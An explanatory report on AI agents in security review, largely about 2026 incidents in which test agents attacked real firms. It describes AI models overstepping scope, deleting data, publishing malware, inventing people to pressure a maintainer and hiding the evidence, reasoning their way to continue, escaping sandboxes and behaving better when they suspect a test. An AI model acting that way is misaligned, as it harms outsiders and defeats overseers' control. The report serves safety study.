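AI code review also varies from run to run. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from IBM Research that uses conventional software to pick out suspicious places in code and a language model to judge them. They ran it ten times on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library. The conventional software picked out the same 8,115 places every time. The model reported a similar number of flaws in each run, between 125 and 147, but not the same ones. Of the 243 distinct flaws reported across the ten runs, 56 appeared in every run and 55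 in only one. The researchers did not confirm these findings by running the code, so some of the variation concerns false positives.

Variation between runs makes it harder to check a repair. The places the model judged included five of the flaws that Pillow's developers later disclosed. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. If a repair has failed and an agent has a one-in-five chance of reporting the flaw in each run, a single retest would miss it 80% of the time. The client would need 14 clean retests to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). A much better check is to save the exact steps that first exposed the flaw and rerun them as a fixed script, as a scanner would.

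An agent will almost never repeat a whole run exactly. Noumi and colleagues point out that if each of a run's *L* decisions has at most a probability *k* of coming out the same way twice, two runs match throughout with a probability of at most *k*ᴸ. Even if *k* is 99%, that limit is about 37% for 100 decisions and under 1% for 500. Handing some of the decisions to ordinary software therefore helps more than making the model slightly less random. The researchers treat this variation as a drawback of autonomy, but an agent can adapt without varying by chance. If its choices depended only on what it found, it would repeat itself on a target that responded identically.

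An auditor can often reconstruct a scan from the scanner's version and settings, but needs the logs to reconstruct an agent's run. Even a complete log shows only one way the run could have gone. In another of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone who read only the original log might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

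### Design review and code review

If an agent that only reads plans or code finds the name "Larkfield Cycles" in a settings file and confuses the two firms, the result is an error in a report. Such an agent can still vary between runs, stick to an early mistake and be misled by a prompt injection. For example, it might leave a dangerous function out of its findings after reading a code comment that the security team has already approved it. A conventional code scanner doesn't interpret such a comment, although many let developers mark a line to skip.

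Once an agent can run the code, the shop's software might send real requests to whatever address is in the settings file, including the foreign firm's. If the agent can also merge its own changes, a comment that would otherwise have spoiled a report could lead to a new flaw in the live website. For design review, the equivalent step is giving the agent access to the systems the plans describe, for instance to check whether a diagram is up to date.

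### The view that the difference is overstated

Some security professionals think people exaggerate the difference between agents and older threats. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar, writing for the security vendor Sophos, says it matters "surprisingly little" whether an AI or a human is attacking. The agent that broke into Hugging Face used familiar methods, and existing detection systems caught it. McKerchar therefore recommends familiar defenses: blocking whole techniques rather than individual flaws, protecting accounts and passwords, and leaving few routes between sensitive systems and the internet. In *The OpenAI agent didn’t “go rogue”. The containment failed*, the security testing company CovertSwarm likewise blames the barriers around the agent.

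This is convincing advice for a company that wants to keep intruders out, since a strong password stops both people and agents. But someone who orders a test also needs to know whether the tool will stay on its target. McKerchar sees a real difference here, warning in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that authorising a model to attack one target doesn't limit where it goes, and that it may attack the client's suppliers without anyone's permission. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

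Many of the older rules do carry over, as the usual clauses in the rules of engagement show:

| Clause | With a scanner | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted addresses | The list is the scanner's input | The agent may find other addresses, so something must block them |
| Permitted hours | Ending the scan is usually enough | Programs that the agent started may also need stopping |
| Forbidden activities | The user switches off the relevant checks | The agent may reach the same result with new code, so the clause should name the forbidden effect |
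| Tools | The name and version reveal most of what the tool will do | The client also needs to know the model, its tools and its passwords |

AI agents are in some ways more like human testers than scanners. Human testers also choose their steps as they go, write code, reuse passwords and get different results from one week to the next. They can do catastrophic damage with a simple tool or one mistyped command. Rules for human testers cover much of what rules for scanners leave out, but they rely on the tester's judgement. A professional who came across the foreign Larkfield would probably know that a shared name gives no permission to break in, and wouldn't attack another server because of instructions in a product review.

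Every copy of a model may also share the same misunderstanding, which can spoil many tests, while one person's misunderstanding usually spoils only one. In Anthropic's exercise, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional one and attacked it.

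## What happened when AI agents under test reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted without permission against real companies or people during security tests. Most of the agents were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice challenge in which the player breaks into a mock system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The incidents are the best public evidence on whether agents stay within their scope, because the testers could see what the agents did and, in many cases, read the models' written reasoning.

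### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

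The conditions were much the same each time. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompt also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, separate programs that normally block requests and actions that look like hacking.

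| Model | What came before | What it did to outsiders | Once the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outside party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | Hardly considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | Reached several hundred rows of a company's live data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
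| Claude Mythos 5 | It saw a possible solution in a public software library | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Raised the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Stopped after it recognised a real company |

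Opus 4.7 treated a matching name as permission. A list of permitted systems would directly address that mistake, and Anthropic thinks such a list would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. Mythos 5 wrote at one point that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026. A list is less certain to help with that mistake, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may see no harm in accessing any system.

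The research model's decision to stop looks like the behaviour a client would want, but it came after the break-in, and the model rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the moment. Opus 4.6 tried to end its task as soon as it had lost its target, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and looked for other machines between attempts.

The incidents mostly went unnoticed at the time. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. On 24 July it found the first three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it wrote to the organisations affected. The two organisations it could reach at first had detected nothing. The quickest response came from the software library, whose security system removed Mythos 5's package within an hour.

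### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran one challenge on them 122 times, using seven models. Like Anthropic, it had switched off the developers' classifiers, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary before.

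AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

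In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The human maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so this concealment was new and more worrying. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

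AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

An alert from the institute's general security monitoring about unusual data leaving a test system exposed the incident on the fourth day. Nothing was monitoring what the agents did. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They cut off internal access to the most capable models and worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there and warn the people the agents had contacted.

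### Google's and Meta's cases

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems. The model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the incidents happened in May, during exercises run by Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner. Once again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company and internet access was open by mistake. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, nearly two months before the public heard about the break-ins.

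Meta disclosed a similar case in August, involving its model Muse Spark 1.1 and another outside evaluation. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI provided a connection deliberately. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the common factor.

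Irregular has acknowledged that the same security issues were behind the Gemini incidents and those of other developers. Because one firm's problem accounts for several of the cases, the number of developers affected is poor evidence of how often testing firms leave a network open. It is better evidence about the models, since the affected developers train theirs separately and each had at least one that attacked a real business when it could.

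### Why the two rates can't be compared

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Ten in 122 is about 1 in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. The difference doesn't show that Claude almost never leaves its scope or that AISI was extraordinarily careless.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model broke into a real system, while AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. Including failed attempts could have raised Anthropic's figure but not lowered it.

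The runs also differed. Anthropic searched a large collection of exercises, and in many of them the agent may have had a task it could solve and no reason to look elsewhere. AISI ran one hard challenge repeatedly, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI doesn't think this explains all of the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI's agents also had open access to the internet, whereas Anthropic's had been told they had none.

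The two organisations also differed in how thoroughly they looked. AISI ran automated scans and had experts read a small set of runs, while Anthropic relied on an automated search, which missed an incident.

AISI's runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the ten affected runs are weaker evidence of a general tendency than ten separate decisions would be. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but that doesn't show their incident rate is zero. Even if all five had the same true rate of 6.6% and every run was independent, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no incidents in 44 runs.

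A client would most like to know how often an agent attacks an outsider when it is stuck on its task and can reach the outsider. Neither figure gives that rate, because neither source reports how many of its runs met both conditions.

### What customers' tests have in common with these

AISI stresses that the models are not commercially available in the configuration it used. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reassuring for most of Anthropic's customers, but it does not cover penetration tests, where the client asks for an attack.

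The agents in these incidents ran without the safeguards that public models have, but that difference is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic ran the classifiers from a public model, Claude Fable 5, over the records of its first three incidents, and they would have blocked every one. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions for the exercise. They also flagged more than 40% of the model's later turns, including many from before it had reached the public internet. The classifiers detected hacking largely regardless of whether the target was in scope, so they would presumably stop an authorised penetration test just as quickly. A testing firm that wants an agent to carry out attacks therefore needs a version with fewer restrictions, such as the one OpenAI offers to approved security users, which makes the test more like the ones that led to the incidents.

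The automated check in Claude Code, which looks at each action in turn, let more ordinary work through but was less dependable. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the check had instructions to allow.

Other conditions apply more directly to customers' tests. An agent often needs a network connection to reach the client's systems. Targets can go offline, and different companies can have the same name. Runs can also be long, and those in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

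The most helpful difference is that a real test involves no fictional company, so the client can tell the agent that every system is real and that only the listed ones are in scope. This removes the justification Mythos 5 relied on but not Opus 4.7's, because Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real and proceeded on the assumption that someone had given permission.

### The dispute over the cause

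In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic said that it had told the models they had no internet access and that test networks often contain realistic details, so a model might reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own.

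In September, after a closer look, Anthropic changed its mind and called the behaviour misaligned. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could do harm.

Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's run. One set began just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet prevented the upload, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of replays.

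Mythos 5's answers also depended on things that should have been irrelevant. In 13% of its answers, it said its actions might cause real harm, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as private. When it said there was some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model retracted that statement 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its plans only 7% of the time. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

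None of these methods can establish what a model believes. The replays start from a record that already contains the model's earlier steps, and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to grade the results. Still, the company had good reason to prefer its July explanation, so the decision to abandon that explanation deserves some weight.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it regrets one decision about training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version because it worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and because its employees found the other version more usable. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning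 from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. This matters to anyone buying a testing agent, because the persistence that helps an agent find a way in may also make it less willing to give up.

In its 23 October assessment of the AISI incident, Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of invented people "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) likewise reports that the model severely overreached.

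Other people put more of the blame on how the tests were set up. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted its agents' network access. Given that and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment in Scientific American as reasonable practice, but agreed that monitoring designed for the experiment should have been running from the start. In Google's public statement, Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, said that the company had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

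METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, will provide an outside view. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts well beyond those from the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. By late October, AISI was also sharing its records with METR for an independent review.

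The two explanations are compatible. The open network let the agents reach real companies, and the models' behaviour explains why they attacked once they got there. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, so a company that can fully isolate its tests may not need to know which explanation matters more. A client testing a live system can't isolate it completely, so the model's behaviour matters more there.

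### Replaying the UK incident

AISI published its own replays on the same day as Anthropic's October assessment. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

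With about four added facts, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, and the model still kept attacking in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

People normally put limits in an agent's instructions rather than in its own notes, so a client's instruction might have more effect than those notes. Scope reminders did have a strong effect in Anthropic's replays, but the effect faded within a few turns, and a penetration test may last for thousands of turns.

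An agent that correctly answers a client's questions about its scope before a test may still attack targets outside that scope. Mythos 5 could have answered such questions correctly and attacked the maintainer anyway. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed a gap.

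Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In the most common one, which Mythos 5 used in 90% of its answers, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no equally bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, whereas a model that was simply poor at weighing evidence should have made some mistakes in that direction too. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and can't confirm it.

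### Whether newer models keep to their limits

A replay begins with an attack already under way, so it can't show how often a model would start one. AISI therefore wrote 100 new scenarios, each a simulated security challenge with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. It recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built three other tests. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the scope. The second was a set of ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the released models Anthropic tested carried it out. The table covers AISI's scenarios and Anthropic's first two tests.

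| Model, oldest first | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst on every measure in the table, and the two later models did much better, though how much better depends on the test. Opus 5 looks almost harmless in AISI's scenarios but took a severely harmful action in nearly a third of Anthropic's runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and the program that ran its exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. Results also varied when Anthropic replayed the original incidents. Opus 5 refused to continue every time it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never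 when it took over from the research model. A single percentage for how well a model keeps to its scope is therefore not very informative without a description of the test.

OpenAI's models moved in the other direction. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of restraint, because when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning rather than harm or scope. A more skilled model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead.

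The harder problem is that newer models increasingly suspect their behaviour is being tested, and a model that suspects this generally behaves well. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test in 45% of its answers, and the later Claude models were much better at this.

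As a hypothetical example, suppose a model breaks its limits in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured rate is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 39%. If a later version suspects a test in 92% of runs and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.4 × 0.08, or about 3%. The drop would look like a great improvement, although the model would be no safer when it didn't suspect a test. More generally, if the measured rate is *m* and the model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, its rate in the remaining runs is *m*/(1 − *s*), provided that suspicion always prevents the behaviour. Developers could help by publishing both *m* and *s*, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

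According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. AISI says it can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic's experiment with impossible tasks is the best evidence for training, because it compared copies of the same model. But it measured them in simulated scenarios, so suspicion of being tested could have affected that result too.

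These doubts affect a client's test in two opposite ways. An agent working on a real company's systems, with real customers, has less reason to suspect that its character is being tested, so it may behave worse than the published figures suggest. It also has less reason to think that its surroundings are fake. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was a simulation, so a client who makes clear that everything is real may see fewer such actions. This won't always work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model mistook real systems for a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's internal work.

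## How reliable AI findings are without a human check

An agent that stays on its target can still report a flaw that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Researchers measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that appear in the report. If a system has 30 flaws and an agent reports 20, of which 15 are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. A person who checks the report can raise precision to 100% by removing the five false findings, but has to examine the system again to raise recall.

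### Code review and curl

One of the most detailed public records of AI code review comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is used in phones, cars and games consoles. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported real vulnerabilities. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts that more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% did in 2025. He blames the drop largely on people passing on the mistakes of language models. The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026 to remove the financial incentive to send in invented flaws.

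The share then recovered to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a later post by Stenberg, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. The number of reports also grew, to more than one a day. The bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years. In 2026 the project had confirmed 81 by November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Models improved in the same months that the reward ended, so we can't tell from these figures which change did more for quality, but a maintainer can no longer dismiss a report just because an AI wrote it.

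In late October curl enrolled in a free scanning service from Anthropic. The company normally has people review its models' findings before it sends them to a project, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. The first batch claimed 45 vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers gave an initial verdict on each:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
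| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The project has raised its threshold for the lowest severity rating, so another project might have accepted more of the findings as vulnerabilities.

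Precision figures mean little without a definition of a real finding. Anthropic claims a true positive rate of 94.2% for its AI-found flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions that rate, partly because curl had refused to call many of the reports vulnerabilities. Curl's verdicts are close to Anthropic's figure if a true positive only has to be a real bug, but far below it if the bug must also endanger someone.

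The maintainers mostly added a judgement about consequences. Users had never run into many of the bugs, and whether such a bug is dangerous depends on how people use curl. An outside specialist may not know this either. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

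Vendors tend to publish only their successes. AISLE, which sells an AI code analyser, counts 29 valid findings in curl from the months before the bounty ended, and curl now uses its product. That is good evidence that the tool finds real problems, but to work out its precision, a buyer would also need the number of findings that curl's maintainers rejected.

### From finding a flaw to merging a fix

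In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with conventional tools, and could not intervene once the contest began. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

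The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could measure what share of them the systems found, which was 86%. But that figure combines all seven systems, and a company that ran only one would probably find fewer of the flaws.

For most findings, the systems had to supply a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program fail in the way the flaw allows. Another task in the final shows why proofs are useful. The organisers gave the teams 13 reports like those a conventional code scanner produces, eight of them right and five wrong. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, compares how the systems judged them. Three systems relied mainly on matching a report to a working proof. Two of these made no mistakes, though one judged only a single report, and the third accepted two of the wrong reports after matching them to the wrong proofs. None of the three could reject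 a report, because the lack of a proof doesn't show that a report is false. Two other systems let a language model decide and judged all 13 reports, but got only nine and ten right.

A proof helps much less in judging a fix. If a program no longer fails on the input that used to break it, the patch may have removed the flaw or only blocked that one input. The organisers therefore inspected the patches by hand after the contest. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), they wanted correct patches rather than ones that only stopped the proof from working and passed the program's tests.

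*SoK* measures the effect of that inspection. The researchers gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and a small patching program called MultiRetrieval. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automated check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts rejected 20 of those patches (38%). They also rejected 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval patches that had passed (46%). Some rejected patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One prevented a crash in an image program but left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

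The contest's two leading systems did better, with 84% and 79% of their patches judged correct. Two others managed only 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. Newer models have since surpassed the ones all of these systems used.

Newer models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six recent vulnerabilities in real software. A successful patch had to close every known way to exploit the flaw without making unintended changes, and both models had a low success rate. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so an ordinary flaw with a good description would probably be easier to patch.

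A bad patch can be worse than no patch. If it stops the proof-of-concept exploit from working without fixing the flaw, the team closes the report and the flaw remains. In curl's batch, the one completely wrong finding had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it reported. Merging patches automatically would have put that vulnerability into a program with perhaps thirty billion installations.

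OSS Scanner finds flaws, usually supplies a way to reproduce them and often drafts a patch, but the maintainers of the scanned project judge each finding and decide what to merge. Stenberg found that a few of the draft patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to work through a long report and write the fix.

Based on this evidence, a company can reasonably let an agent search for flaws unsupervised, and can trust its findings more when they come with a working proof. It has much less reason to let the agent merge its own security fixes.

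### Design review

Much less evidence exists for design review. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, May 2026) compared two tools that list threats to a system from its plans. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed themselves, uses a language model, while Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool uses a fixed library of threats. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of two practice applications, and an expert checked how many of the applications' known flaws their lists covered.

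| Application and input to ThreMoLIA | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a mock bank, basic input | 63 | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, with project documents added | 63 | 54 | 35 |
| VulnBank, with further documents added | 63 | 52 | 35 |
| VulnBank, last two results combined | 63 | 58 | 35 |

Ten of VulnBank's flaws concerned its AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool missed all ten. Without them, the combined ThreMoLIA result covers 48 of 53 flaws (91%) and Microsoft's tool covers 35 (66%), so ThreMoLIA's advantage doesn't come only from the AI customer support flaws.

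The study measured recall but not precision, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if it matches no known flaw, because the number of valid threats has no upper limit. That is a fair point about threat modelling, but it is still unclear how much of an architect's time the tool would waste.

The study also compared one tool with another, rather than with people. Van Landuyt and colleagues have compared AI tools with experts and novices, and Adamov and colleagues cite that benchmark for its finding that no single way of prompting works best. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G phone networks into standard categories such as tampering and denial of service. They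 found fundamental limitations that they don't expect larger models or more training data alone to fix. But sorting threats is only a small part of a design review, and none of these studies establishes how an agent would compare with an experienced architect on a real company's plans.

Better studies may take a while, because a missed assumption is much harder to check than a working exploit. In the earlier bicycle shop example, the courier's system sends the website a message when a parcel arrives, and the shop then refuses to refund that parcel as lost. The plans show an arrow from the courier to the website. Everyone at the shop assumes that only the courier can send the message, so nobody has written this down.

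If an agent suspects that a stranger could send a false message, the shop can try it on the staging copy and get a clear answer, but it won't know to run that test if the agent misses the threat. The review lists twelve other sensible threats, and the person checking the list can confirm them all without noticing that one is missing. The shop might learn of the assumption only when customers complain about missing bicycles.

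Running the same agent again may not reveal the flaws it missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in another, and the same method can estimate how many flaws two reviews have missed. If one review finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the total is about *ab*/*c*, provided the reviews are independent. ThreMoLIA's two sets of results for VulnBank covered 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 between them, so 48 appeared in both. The estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48, or 58.5, which suggests that the two reviews together missed at most one flaw, but they missed five. Both reviews came from the same model, which can miss the same flaws each time, so they may not have been independent.

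*ThreatForest* (2026), which describes an AI tool that maps out possible attacks, acknowledges a similar risk that two families of models share blind spots. The tool rejects threats to components that don't exist and asks an expert to flag any other false ones. This improves precision but not recall, because an expert who only removes threats from a list doesn't add the ones the tool missed. A company would get more from its architect by asking for a list of assumptions before showing them the agent's review. Someone who reads the agent's list first may trust it because of automation bias, which also weakens approval gates.

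### Penetration testing

Penetration testing produces the strongest evidence about individual findings, because someone can repeat the attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two. It tested them on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, could spend up to ten hours actively working. The researchers also ran six existing agents and two versions of their own, ARTEMIS, which checks its own findings before submitting them. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it.

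Two of the existing agents refused the task and another stalled early on. The rest submitted findings, and the table adds them up from the study's results:

| Who tested | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| The ten professionals | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Existing agents, three configurations | 19 | 12 (63%) |

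The better version of ARTEMIS came second on a score that combined the difficulty and seriousness of the findings, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But about a third of the agents' submissions were wrong, compared with 3% of the professionals'. The study's abstract reports an 82% valid rate and a cost of $18 an hour, but these figures come from different versions. Only 55% of the $18 version's findings were valid, and the 82% version cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

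Some of ARTEMIS's mistakes would have been obvious to a person at a screen. When the server answered "200 OK", the code for a successful request, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords. The login had failed, and the server had sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS also struggled with anything that needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor configuration errors on that page and moved on.

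The human testers missed flaws too. None of them found the one in an old server, because their browsers refused to open its outdated page. The AI tool ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had trouble with recognising where a flaw might be rather than with exploiting it. A person who knows the network could therefore help an agent by telling it where to look, as well as by checking its results.

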